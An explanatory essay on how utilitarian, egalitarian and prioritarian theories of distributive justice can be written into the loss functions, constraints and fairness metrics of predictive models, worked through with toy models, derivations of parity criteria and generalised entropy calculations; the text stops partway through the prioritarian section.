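# Encoding egalitarian, prioritarian and sufficientarian justice in the loss functions of predictive models

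## How a loss function distributes benefits and harms

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with how benefits and burdens should be divided among the members of a society. Philosophers have mostly applied it to income, property and opportunities. Over roughly the past fifteen years, computer scientists have also applied it to predictive models, which are programs that learn from past records to predict something about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and public agencies use these predictions to decide how to treat people. The predictions are sometimes wrong, and more often for some people than for others. A model therefore distributes benefits and harms across a population, and its designer has some control over that distribution.

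Much of that control lies in the single number that a learning algorithm minimises or maximises when it fits a model. This number has to combine the results for thousands or millions of people. A designer can add the results up, look only at the worst of them, penalise the gaps between them, or count how many people fall below a threshold. Each of these choices corresponds to a position that philosophers had already developed and debated.

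### Predictions, losses and risk

A bank deciding whether to approve a loan knows some of the applicant's features, x, such as income and credit history. It wants to predict the target, y, which is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if not. A predictive model is a function f that turns the features into a guess at y, written f(x). The bank cannot see y when it decides, but it has records of past borrowers for whom it knows both x and y, and it uses these as training examples.

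A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is, given the true outcome. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. When a model outputs a number instead of a yes or no, a common choice is the squared loss, (y − f(x))². The risk of a model is its expected loss over a population, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan define an optimal classifier as any classifier that minimizes this risk. With the zero-one loss, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

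The choice of loss function partly determines who receives a benefit. A bank, for example, might lend to applicants it predicts will repay. If p is the probability that an applicant with given features will repay, and both kinds of error carry a loss of 1, the best rule predicts repayment whenever p is above 0.5. If the bank instead assigns four times as much loss to lending to a defaulter as to refusing someone who would have repaid, predicting repayment has an expected loss of 4(1 − p) and predicting default has an expected loss of p. The best rule then predicts repayment only when p is above 0.8, so an applicant with p = 0.7 would get a loan under the first loss function but not under the second.

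A bank cannot compute a model's risk over a whole population, so it computes the average loss on a sample, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and searches a family of candidate models for the one with the lowest value. This method, called empirical risk minimisation, is the basis of much of machine learning. Usually no model in the family predicts everyone perfectly, so there are errors to distribute, and past a certain point a change to the model that helps some people hurts others.

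The simplest way to turn a prediction into a decision, as Baumann (2025) describes it in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, is to set a threshold τ and decide yes if the predicted score exceeds τ and no otherwise. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, argue that researchers would make better use of theories of justice if they separated the prediction task (estimating y) from the decision task (choosing the rule for allocating the resource). Much technical work nevertheless builds justice into the training of the predictor and treats each person's loss as a harm to that person.

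### Objectives, constraints and metrics

The training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm minimises or maximises when it fits a model, usually the average loss. A constraint is a condition that a model must meet; the algorithm optimises the objective only among the models that meet it. An evaluation metric is a quantity used to judge a finished model, whether or not the algorithm also used it in training.

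The same quantity can serve in any of these roles. Take the gap between two groups in their false positive rates, that is, in how often people whose true outcome is 0 get a prediction of 1. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, explain why one might want to keep this gap small where false positives do the damage, as when a court locks up people who would have committed no crime. An auditor can compute the gap after training, as a metric. A designer can rule out gaps above a certain size, as a constraint. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write the general form of such a constraint as

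|E[g | group 1] − E[g | group 0]| ≤ ε

where g is some aspect of the model's performance, ε is the largest permissible gap, and the comparison may cover whole groups or only some of their members (here, those whose true outcome is 0). Or the designer can put the gap into the objective as a penalty, and minimise the average loss plus λ times the gap.

Using the gap as a constraint, a penalty or a metric leads to different models. A constraint rules out any model whose gap exceeds ε, however accurate it is. A penalty allows a larger gap if it lowers the average loss enough, and the weight λ determines how much is enough. A metric has no effect on the model until somebody acts on it.

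Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, suggests that moral theories that judge by consequences can be encoded as weights on people's outcomes in the objective, while theories that start from rights can be encoded as constraints on the pursuit of accuracy. This distinction is helpful but loose, since a demand for equality can also be added to the objective as a penalty.

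Metrics need as much moral scrutiny as objectives. Diaz (2024) argues this in *Pessimistic Evaluation* for search engines and recommender systems, which researchers nearly always judge by their mean usefulness across users. Researchers can check a measure of usefulness to one user against that user's preferences. They often have no such signal for a measure that combines many users, so choosing one requires an argument about how usefulness ought to be distributed. For example, if the worst-served user's results improve until they reach the median, the mean rises but the median does not change.

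### Average loss as a utilitarian sum

Utilitarianism ranks distributions by their total benefit. According to Parfit (1997), utilitarians care only about the size of the resulting benefits, not whether the person who gains was already well off. Ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, has the same form. If each person's benefit is one minus their loss, uᵢ = 1 − ℓᵢ, then the average benefit is one minus the average loss, so the model with the lowest average loss has the highest average benefit. It also has the highest total benefit, because the population is the same whichever model the designer picks.

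Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, spell out what this involves. Economists use the name social welfare function for a rule that turns everyone's benefits into one score for the whole distribution. The version that Rosenfeld and Xu work with is a weighted average,

welfare = E[w(x) · u(x, y; π)]

where π is the policy that settles who gets what, u is the benefit to a person with features x and outcome y, and w(x) is a weight that a social planner chooses. Accuracy, the probability that f(x) = y, turns out to be a special case. It results if people benefit from correct predictions and from nothing else, if a correct prediction is worth the same to everybody, if the prediction itself is the outcome (with no further decision in between), and if every weight equals 1.

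On this reading, correct predictions are a scarce resource, and training a model allocates them. Rosenfeld and Xu object that a designer who maximises accuracy takes a position on equity without meaning to. If a correct prediction is worth v to a person, and v varies between people, the objective becomes E[v · 1{f(x) = y}], where 1{f(x) = y} is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Maximising this directs accuracy to where it produces the most value, which changes the allocation but keeps it utilitarian.

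A toy example from Morgenstern and Roth shows that weighting everyone's errors equally can leave a minority with all of the errors. Two thirds of a population belong to a majority and one third to a minority. The model predicts a label from one yes-or-no feature and may not use group membership. The label always equals the feature in the majority and is always the opposite in the minority. The rule with the lowest average error predicts that the label equals the feature, which gives an error rate of 0 for the majority, 1 for the minority, and 1/3 for the whole population. A model that ignored the feature and always predicted 1 would be wrong half the time in each group, but training to minimize average error would not select it because its average error would be 1/2.

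If the two groups are equal in size, the first rule's average error also rises to 1/2. The two rules then have the same average loss, although one of them makes all its mistakes on a single group. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) makes the general point that a utilitarian sum treats a world where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 as exactly as good as a world where everyone has 0.5. The sum can also favour the more unequal distribution. In an example of Diaz's, benefits of 1, 0 and 0 rank above benefits of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 because they add up to 1 rather than 0.9.

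Average loss is not unfair by definition. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a utilitarian designer weighs everyone's needs equally, and asks why that should not count as fairness. People who speak of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy assume either that accuracy is not what benefits people or that the utilitarian way of distributing it is unjust. Both assumptions may be right, but they need to be supported with arguments.

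Rigobon states that the utilitarian reading requires the loss to measure the harm to each person. Whether it does is disputed, but the choice matters even among standard losses. Suppose one model has errors of 0 and 2 for two people, and another has errors of 1.2 and 1.2. Absolute errors sum to 2 for the first model and 2.4 for the second, so the first is better by that measure. Squared errors sum to 4 and 2.88, so the second is better. Both objectives give each person the same weight, but they differ in how fast harm grows with the size of an error.

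Hu and Chen derive different weights because they start from a different benefit. They treat a positive classification, such as a loan approval, as the good being allocated. They then find the weights wᵢ that would lead a planner who maximises Σ wᵢuᵢ to choose the same allocation as the trained model. These weights are wᵢ = k/mᵢ, where mᵢ is what person i gains from a positive classification and k is a constant. If one applicant would gain 0.2 and another 0.4, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. These differ from the equal weights of 1/n per person that Hu and Chen call Benthamite, after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism.

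The utilitarian reading of ordinary training depends on counting accuracy as the benefit. The weights in Hu and Chen's result exist for any set of classifications, and when the good is all-or-nothing, they leave the planner indifferent between all ways of distributing the same number of approvals. Their existence is therefore weak evidence about the values behind any particular model.

### The other principles

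Utilitarianism's rivals all object, in different ways, to its indifference about who gets the benefits.

Egalitarianism holds that it is in itself bad for some to be worse off than others. Its strictest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* states for material goods, holds that everyone should have the same. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains and losses at low levels of well-being (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, 2025), so a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how others fare. Maximin requires the position of the worst-off to be as good as possible. Stated for losses, it is minimax, which makes the largest loss as small as possible. Its best-known relative is John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only where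 they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Sufficientarianism holds that what matters is that everyone reaches a threshold of having enough. Kuppler and colleagues stress that this standard is absolute, so once everyone has enough, the remaining inequalities do not matter.

Computer scientists do not use "egalitarian" and "prioritarian" consistently. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* and *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) both call maximin "egalitarian", and the latter puts utilitarian and maximin welfare at the two ends of a spectrum with prioritarian views in between. Leben calls maximin "prioritarian". The philosophers' usage is worth keeping because the model that most reduces gaps between people may not be the one that most helps the person at the bottom.

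Malfare is the counterpart of social welfare for harms. It summarises everyone's losses in a score that the designer tries to minimise. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) proposes training fair models by minimising malfare, because it suits tasks already framed as minimising a loss.

### Four models for three groups

To compare the principles, suppose a designer can choose between four models that affect three groups of equal size, A, B and C. Each group's benefit runs from 0 to 1 and can be thought of as the share of its members for whom the model predicts correctly. Its loss is one minus its benefit.

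| | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Benefit to C | Average benefit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Model 3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Model 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The example treats each group as one person whose benefit is the group's average. This keeps the arithmetic easy but hides differences within groups. An average of 0.40 could mean that everyone in C does rather badly, or that some do well and others terribly. This assumption applies until the discussion of individuals and groups.

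Minimising average loss selects Model 1. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 would raise C's benefit by 0.16 but lower A's by 0.10 and B's by 0.15, so total benefit would fall by 0.09. C's lower starting point (0.40, compared with 0.90 or more for A and B) does not affect the calculation.

The preference for Model 1 depends on weighting the groups' benefits equally. A planner who counted C's benefits more than about 1.56 times as heavily as those of A and B (0.25 divided by 0.16) would prefer Model 2. The equal group sizes matter too, because larger groups have more influence on an average over people. If C made up more than about 44 per cent of the population, with A and B splitting the rest evenly, Model 2 would have the lower average loss, and the designer would not need any special concern for C to choose it. If C were a small minority, Model 1's advantage in average loss would be larger than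 in the table, even though nobody in C would be better off.

Model 4 is the only one of the four with perfect equality, but it is worse for every group than either Model 2 or Model 3.

### Choices behind any translation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principles of distributive justice differ in what they consider relevant (income, welfare, opportunities and so on), who the recipients are, and the basis for distribution. Anyone who writes a principle into a model faces the same questions, which amount to four choices: what counts as a benefit, between whom to compare it, who has an equal claim to it, and which pattern of distribution is just. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) builds these choices into a framework for fairness metrics.

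In Kuppler and colleagues' running case, an employment agency has a limited number of places on a support programme and predicts which job seekers will still be out of work in six months. The benefit to a job seeker could be a correct prediction, a place on the programme, or a job at the end of it. The agency could compare individual job seekers, men with women, or the old with the young. It could hold that everyone on its register has an equal claim to help, or that only those who would otherwise stay unemployed have one. It also has to decide whether to distribute the benefit equally, make the total as large as possible, give it first to those in the worst position, or bring everyone up to some minimum.

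People who disagree about whether a model is fair often agree on the pattern of distribution but differ on another choice, such as whom to compare or what counts as the benefit. Leben's invented parole tool, which sorts prisoners into high and low risk, shows how these choices matter even when every comparison applies the same pattern, equality. The tool labels half of the 600 white prisoners and half of the 200 black prisoners high risk, and in both groups 90 per cent of those labelled high risk go on to reoffend. The groups are therefore equal when all prisoners are compared. But among prisoners who do not reoffend, the tool labels about 10 per cent of the white ones and 17 per cent of the black ones high risk, a sizeable gap for someone who thinks that only these prisoners have a claim to release. The gap is larger still if the benefit is accuracy itself. Leben's figures imply that the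 tool is wrong about 8 per cent of the white prisoners and 30 per cent of the black ones, although its average error is about 14 per cent.

The table of four models fixes the first three choices by assumption. The number in each cell is the benefit, the comparison is between A, B and C, and all three have an equal claim. Anyone who accepts these assumptions and still rejects Model 1 is objecting to how it distributes benefits among the three.

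## Egalitarian objectives: penalising or forbidding inequality

An egalitarian objects to Model 1 because group C's benefit, at 0.40, is far below those of the other two groups, at 0.90 and 0.95. If all three groups had a benefit of 0.40, the model would still be bad, but there would be no inequality between the groups.

### Inequality as a complaint

The philosopher Larry Temkin introduces the case for egalitarianism by observing that if Andrea gets one piece of candy and Rebecca gets two, Andrea will immediately protest that this is unfair. In *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), he builds on that reaction to argue that inequality is bad only when, and because, it is unfair to somebody. In his view, it is unfair to a person who does worse than others without deserving less. He adds that the motive for objecting is a sense of fairness, not envy.

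In Temkin's theory, everyone who is worse off than others has a complaint, and inequality is worse the more complaints there are and the larger they are. One can measure a complaint against the best-off person, the average, or everyone who is better off, and then consider only the largest complaint or add them all up. In Model 1, C's complaint is 0.55 against A and 0.35 against the average of 0.75. B has a complaint of 0.05 against A but none against the average. Formal measures of inequality differ in similar ways.

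Hausman (2014) questions the foundation of this view. Two people have a pleasant day's hiking, and the happier one is lucky enough to see an eagle. An egalitarian has to say that it would have been better if the less happy hiker had seen it, even if total well-being had been the same. Calling the inequality "comparatively unfair" does not explain what is bad about it if the phrase just means "unequal".

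The objection has less force when a bank produces the inequality than when nature does. A bank arguably owes its applicants something that nature doesn't owe anyone, and if it serves people with equal claims unequally, they can complain about how it treated them. This reply, however, shifts from telic to deontic egalitarianism. In Parfit's distinction, telic egalitarians think inequality makes an outcome worse in itself, while deontic egalitarians object to inequality because of what people owe one another. A constraint that forbids inequality fits the deontic version fairly well, but a penalty fits the telic version better because it treats inequality as one bad thing to weigh against others.

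Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, brought these ideas to machine learning by interpreting fairness metrics as egalitarian. Baumann and colleagues credit Binns with connecting parity metrics to luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck rather than people's own choices. They also take up Binns's worry that the usual metrics treat a given decision as equally valuable to every population.

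### Deriving the parity constraints

Baumann and colleagues turn the choices of benefit, comparison, claim and pattern into a formula. Let d be the decision about a person (1 for yes, 0 for no) and y the true outcome. The person's benefit is

u = w₁₁·d·y + w₁₀·d·(1 − y) + w₀₁·(1 − d)·y + w₀₀·(1 − d)·(1 − y)

Each weight w is the value of one combination of decision and outcome, with the decision first in the subscript. For a loan, w₁₁ is the value to an applicant of getting the loan and repaying it, and w₁₀ is the value of getting it and defaulting. If the bank refuses the loan, w₀₁ applies to people who would have repaid and w₀₀ to those who would not. For any one person, three of the four terms are zero.

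The groups, G, are socially salient ones such as men and women, where membership plausibly has at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. The claim differentiator, J, is a feature that justifies unequal benefit. People with the same value of J have an equal claim, and the designer compares groups only among them. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*, name deservingness, need and merit as possible grounds for a difference in claims. The designer can therefore use J to encode Temkin's condition that the worse-off person must be no less deserving.

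The egalitarian pattern requires the average benefit to be equal across groups among people with the same claim:

E[U | J = j, G = 0] = E[U | J = j, G = 1]

The best-known fairness criteria follow from this equation once the weights and J are in place. Suppose first that everyone has an equal claim, so that J drops out, and that a yes is worth w₁ and a no is worth w₀ whatever the true outcome. The benefit simplifies to u = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)·d, and the average benefit in group g is

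w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)·P(D = 1 | G = g)

If w₁ and w₀ differ from each other but are the same for both groups, the averages are equal exactly when P(D = 1 | G = 0) = P(D = 1 | G = 1). This is statistical parity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of each group.

Now suppose only people who would repay have a claim. Then J is the true outcome Y, and only Y = 1 counts. Every term with (1 − y) vanishes, leaving u = w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁)·d. By the same steps, the groups' benefits are equal exactly when P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) is the same for both. This is equality of opportunity, or equal true positive rates.

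For predictive parity, J is the decision D, and only D = 1 counts. The terms with (1 − d) are then zero, so u = w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀)·y. The benefits are equal when P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = g) is the same for both groups, that is, when the same share of approved applicants in each group repays.

| Criterion | People with a claim | Difference in value that matters | Rate that must be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
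| Statistical parity | Everyone | Yes or no | P(D = 1) |
| Equality of opportunity | Those with Y = 1 | Yes or no, if y = 1 | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) |
| False positive rate parity | Those with Y = 0 | Yes or no, if y = 0 | P(D = 1 given Y = 0) |
| Predictive parity | Those with D = 1 | Good or bad outcome after a yes | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) |

The pattern of justice is equality in every row, so the criteria differ only in what they assume about benefits and claims.

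### What each constraint assumes about desert and need

Anyone who adopts statistical parity for loans assumes that an applicant who will default has as good a claim to a loan as one who will repay, and gains as much from getting it. The assumption about claims is sometimes right. Baumann and colleagues describe a hospital with an expensive cancer drug that causes serious side effects in some patients. A patient's risk of side effects does not make them less deserving of a life without cancer, so it is reasonable to give all patients an equal claim to the drug.

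The assumption about benefit is wrong in the same case. Suppose a year of untreated cancer has a value of −0.4, treatment without side effects 0, and treatment with side effects −0.8. A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p expects −0.8(1 − p) from treatment, which is better than −0.4 only if p is above 0.5. The hospital treats exactly these patients. If members of a minority tend to have lower values of p, a smaller share of them is treated. To reach statistical parity, the hospital could treat minority patients with p = 0.3, who would expect −0.56 instead of −0.4. It could also withhold treatment from majority patients who would gain from it. Both options equalise treatment by harming patients, which is levelling down.

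Equality of opportunity builds in a view about who deserves what. In lending, as Baumann and colleagues point out, it implies that only people who repay have a legitimate claim, and that the consequences for defaulters are irrelevant to fairness. One could object that a loan can help, or badly hurt, someone who cannot repay it. The same formula can also express need. In Kuppler and colleagues' example of an employment agency, Y = 1 marks the job seekers who will stay unemployed, so conditioning on it gives the claim to those who most need the programme. Whether the principle is about desert or need therefore depends on what the target stands for.

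Predictive parity is harder to defend as a principle of equality among applicants. Only approved applicants have a claim under it, so the claim arises from the decision whose fairness is being judged. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 men, of whom 45 repay, and 10 of 100 women, of whom 9 repay. Predictive parity holds because 90 per cent of approved applicants repay in both groups, regardless of how many of the 90 rejected women would have repaid.

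A related criterion, sufficiency, makes more sense where a prediction sets a price. It requires people with the same prediction to have the same average outcome in every group, so that a given premium reflects the same expected cost for everyone who pays it. Baumann argues that neither statistical parity nor equal error rates suit insurance premiums, defends sufficiency instead, and used it to audit insurance products in Switzerland. Sufficiency is fair only if people at higher risk may fairly be charged more, which a luck egalitarian would dispute where they are not responsible for the risk.

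A strict parity constraint on the benefits themselves permits only Model 4 in the table of four models. If the designer instead allows a gap of up to ε between the best-off and worst-off groups and then minimises average loss, the choice is Model 3 for ε from 0.10 up to 0.29, Model 2 from 0.29 up to 0.55, and Model 1 for larger values.

### Measuring how unequal a model is

Real models rarely achieve exact parity, so a designer often has to choose between several that all fall short of it. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, propose a way to determine which of two unfair models is more unfair. They score the benefit each person gets from a model and then apply an inequality index to those scores, the kind of formula economists use to measure income inequality.

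Their choice is the generalised entropy index. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and an average benefit of μ, it is

GE(α) = 1/(n·α·(α − 1)) · Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

where α can be any constant except 0 and 1. A higher α makes the index more sensitive to differences among the best off, and a lower one to differences among the worst off. Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments. The index is then the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their average.

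In Model 1, the three groups' benefits are about 1.27, 1.20 and 0.53 times the average. The squares of these ratios average about 1.110. Subtracting 1 and halving gives 0.055. The same calculation gives 0.014 for Model 2, 0.002 for Model 3 and 0 for Model 4.

The case for this family of indices rests on axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable measure of inequality should arguably meet:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who gets which benefit.
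- Population invariance: copying the whole population several times over leaves the index unchanged.
- The transfer principle, also known as the Pigou-Dalton principle: moving benefit from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, lowers the index. (This is stricter than the version that only rules out making things worse.)
- Zero-normalisation: the index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit.

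Generalised entropy also splits into inequality between groups and inequality within them, and it is scale-invariant, so multiplying every benefit by the same number does not change it.

An egalitarian could accept the four listed axioms and still object to scale invariance. If every benefit doubles, the index stays the same even though C is twice as far behind A. Someone who measures complaints by the size of the shortfall would say that inequality has grown. Economists often want scale invariance because they compare incomes across currencies and decades, but a designer who compares models for the same people on the same scale has less reason to want it.

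The index also depends on how many people are worse off, which a simple gap does not. In a hypothetical example from Speicher and colleagues, 70 per cent of the people whose true outcome is negative belong to one group and 30 per cent to another. One classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller, and a second reverses these rates. The gap is 0.2 in both cases, but the index, calculated on the groups' average benefits, is 0.06 when the larger group does worse and 0.04 when the smaller one does. This makes sense if one adds up complaints, since more people have a complaint in the first case, but it is awkward for anyone whose main worry is that models serve minorities poorly.

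To measure unfairness between individuals, Speicher and colleagues score benefit as

b = ŷ − y + 1

where ŷ is the prediction and y is the label the person deserves. A correct prediction is worth 1, an undeserved favourable one (a false positive) is worth 2, and an undeserved refusal (a false negative) is worth 0. One of their examples has ten people, five of whom deserve a loan. A classifier that wrongly refuses two of them and wrongly approves two others has an index of 0.2. Another, with three mistakes of each kind, has an index of 0.3.

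This scoring treats the recorded outcome y as a measure of what people deserve. Someone the model correctly refuses gets the same benefit as someone it correctly approves, so a model that makes no mistakes has an index of 0 however many people it turns away. That is defensible if y does record what people deserve, but much less so if, say, an applicant would default because of an illness.

When predictions are imperfect, approving people indiscriminately can lower the index. Suppose that a model cannot tell applicants apart and 20 per cent of them deserve a loan. Refusing everyone is right 80 per cent of the time and gives an index of 0.125. Approving everyone is right only 20 per cent of the time but lowers the index to about 0.025, because nobody has a benefit of 0 and the average benefit is higher. Speicher and colleagues prove that, in this kind of case, approving everyone minimises the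 index. They found a similar pattern in two real datasets, one on income and one on reoffending. As they made ordinary classifiers reject more people, the index kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell. On the reoffending data, the most accurate of three classifiers (67 per cent) also had the highest index, 0.151, and the least accurate (65 per cent) had the lowest, 0.134.

Minimising an inequality index on its own is therefore a poor training objective. Few egalitarians would want to anyway, since few think equality is all that matters.

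### Putting a price on inequality

Temkin and most other egalitarians are pluralists, who value equality alongside other things such as total well-being. The simplest objective for a pluralist adds a penalty to ordinary training:

average loss + λ · (benefit of the best-off group − benefit of the worst-off group)

The gap in brackets is the largest complaint in Temkin's sense, measured against the best off. The objective is 0.25 + 0.55λ for Model 1 and 0.28 + 0.29λ for Model 2, so Model 2 has the lower objective when λ exceeds about 0.12.

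| | Average loss | Gap | Index (α = 2) | Has the lowest penalised loss when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.055 | below 0.12 |
| Model 2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.014 | between 0.12 and 0.42 |
| Model 3 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.002 | between 0.42 and 1.4 |
| Model 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | above 1.4 |

λ is an exchange rate. It is the amount of average benefit that the designer would give up to narrow the gap by one unit. A pluralist with λ = 0.2 would accept a fall of 0.02 in average benefit to close the gap by 0.10, but not a fall of 0.03. One can also work backwards from a choice. Someone who thinks Model 2 is the best of the four must, if this objective captures their view at all, value equality at between 0.12 and 0.42. To choose Model 4 they would have to give up more than 1.4 units of average benefit for each unit of gap.

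Rewriting the objective shows what this exchange rate does to each group. With three equal groups, minimising the penalised loss is the same as maximising

(1/3 − λ) · best-off + 1/3 · middle + (1/3 + λ) · worst-off

When λ is small, the penalty shifts weight from the best-off group to the worst-off one. When λ is above 1/3, the best-off group's weight is negative, so a gain to that group counts against a model even if nobody else loses by it. Model 3 scores best only when λ is in this range. A pluralist who refuses to count anyone's gain as bad can therefore use this objective to justify Model 2 but not Model 3. In general, the limit on λ equals the best-off group's share of the population. If that group made up a tenth of the population, its weight would turn negative once λ exceeded 0.1.

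The value of λ is meaningful only relative to the inequality measure it multiplies. If the designer penalises the generalised entropy index instead of the gap, the choice among the same four models changes at λ values of about 0.73, 6.9 and 61.

A penalty and a constraint can also lead to different choices, even when the designer can set λ and ε freely. Suppose a fifth model has an average loss of 0.33 and a gap of 0.20. A designer who permits a gap of up to 0.20 would choose it, since Models 1 and 2 break the limit and Models 3 and 4 have higher losses. A designer who uses a penalty would not choose it at any value of λ, because its penalised loss is lower than Model 2's only if λ is above about 0.56, and lower than Model 3's only if λ is below 0.3.

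Researchers can set an exchange rate between accuracy and equality with little argument. For example, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, build classifiers that link people in a network and pull the predictions for linked people closer together. To choose the settings for each design, they maximise accuracy minus the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions, minus a measure of how much predictions differ between similar people. They give the three terms equal weight, so in effect λ = 1 and a one-point gain in accuracy counts the same as a one-point reduction in the gap between groups.

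In this case the result does not depend much on the rate λ. Averaged over three standard datasets, the design that links each person to their nearest neighbours narrowed the gap by 13.2 percentage points compared with ordinary logistic regression, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Even a designer with a λ of 0.13 would have accepted that loss. Where narrowing the gap reduces accuracy more, designers would need to justify their choice of λ, even if they chose equal weighting, because it is no more neutral than any other value.

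### How the scoring of benefit changes the result

Constraints, indices and penalties all use numbers for how much each person benefits, and changing these numbers can change which model is the most equal. The table of four models assumes that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone. If it is instead worth one and a half times as much to members of C, perhaps because they have less to fall back on when a prediction is wrong, C's benefits under the four models become 0.60, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.75. The index is then about 0.018 for Model 1, 0.002 for Model 2, 0.013 for Model 3 and 0.020 for Model 4. By the index, Model 2 is now the most equal of the four, and Model 4, which is equally accurate for every group, is the least equal. The gap is also smallest for Model 2, at 0.10, but largest for Model 1.

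This is a numerical version of Binns's worry about uniform valuation. The framework of Baumann and colleagues can accommodate it by letting the weights differ between groups, but the derivations of the parity criteria hold only if the weights are the same. If a loan is worth more to one group than to another, equal approval rates no longer mean equal benefits.

The index also depends on the relative values assigned to different mistakes. Suppose two lenders each assess the same ten applicants. Lender P's only mistakes are approving three people who will default, and Lender Q's only mistakes are refusing two people who would have repaid. With the scoring that Speicher and colleagues use, the index is about 0.06 for P and 0.125 for Q, so P treats its applicants more equally. If the benefit is instead 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the index is about 0.21 for P and still 0.125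 for Q, so Q treats its applicants more equally.

The index also depends on where zero is set. Speicher and colleagues add 1 in their formula so that no benefit is negative. If they added 4 instead, every difference between people would stay the same, but the index would be slightly lower for Q (0.0055) than for P (0.0057). An index based on ratios to the average needs a true zero, a level at which a person gets no benefit at all. Income has one, but it is hard to say what it would be for a prediction. Parity constraints do not have this problem, because adding a constant to every weight raises both sides of the equation equally.

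Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also report the generalised entropy index, with α = 2, but they score a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a share a of the predictions is correct, the average benefit is a and so is the average squared benefit, which makes the index

½ · (1/a − 1)

The index depends only on accuracy. The paper describes it as improving for all five of its designs, although all five were less accurate on average than logistic regression. Under the paper's definition, a fall in accuracy on any one dataset must raise the index, so the reported improvement is poor evidence of greater equality. A model that makes all its mistakes on one minority also has the same index as an equally accurate model that spreads them evenly. Because minimising the index means maximising accuracy, this choice of benefit makes an egalitarian measure rank models in the same order as the utilitarian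 sum it was supposed to correct.

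## Prioritarian objectives: giving more weight to those who have less

A prioritarian objects to Model 1 because group C's benefit of 0.40 is low, whatever the gap between C and the other groups. To a prioritarian, a gain to people at 0.40 matters more than an equal gain to people at 0.90, and it would matter just as much if groups A and B did not exist.

### Absolute levels

In his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit calls this the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compares it to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, benefits to badly off people matter more because of how badly off they are, whether or not anyone else is better off.

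Arneson (2014) contrasts prioritarianism with egalitarianism more sharply. On the prioritarian view, it does not matter at all how one person's position compares with another's. The legal scholar Matthew Adler developed this idea into a method for judging public policy in his book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*. As Voorhoeve explains in a review, Adler would rank policies by the expected sum of people's utilities, after transforming them to give more weight to the worse off.

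Utilitarians often favour the badly off too, but only because the badly off are often easier to help, whereas prioritarians would favour them even when they are harder to help. This matters for predictive models because the group that a model serves worst may well be the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict, in which case a utilitarian designer would put the effort elsewhere.

### From weights to a formula

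Let w(b) be the weight of a small gain to someone whose benefit is b. A prioritarian holds that w is always positive and falls as b rises. Nothing about other people enters into it. Adding up these weights from 0 to b gives the moral value of a person's having b:

g(b) = ∫₀ᵇ w(t) dt

The function g increases because the weights are positive, and it is strictly concave (it flattens out as b grows) because they fall. Since one person's contribution does not depend on anyone else's, the value of a whole distribution is the sum

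g(b₁) + g(b₂) + … + g(bₙ)

A prioritarian designer trains the model to maximise this sum. If w were constant, g would be a straight line and the sum would be utilitarian.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines prioritarianism by the same formula and reports a theorem in its favour. Suppose that a ranking depends only on how well off people are, not on who they are, and that any gain counts as an improvement if nobody loses. If the ranking also satisfies the strict Pigou-Dalton principle, separability and continuity (small changes in benefit never reverse a clear preference), it must take the form of a sum of this kind. Utilitarianism fails only the Pigou-Dalton condition, since it is indifferent to the transfers that principle favours.

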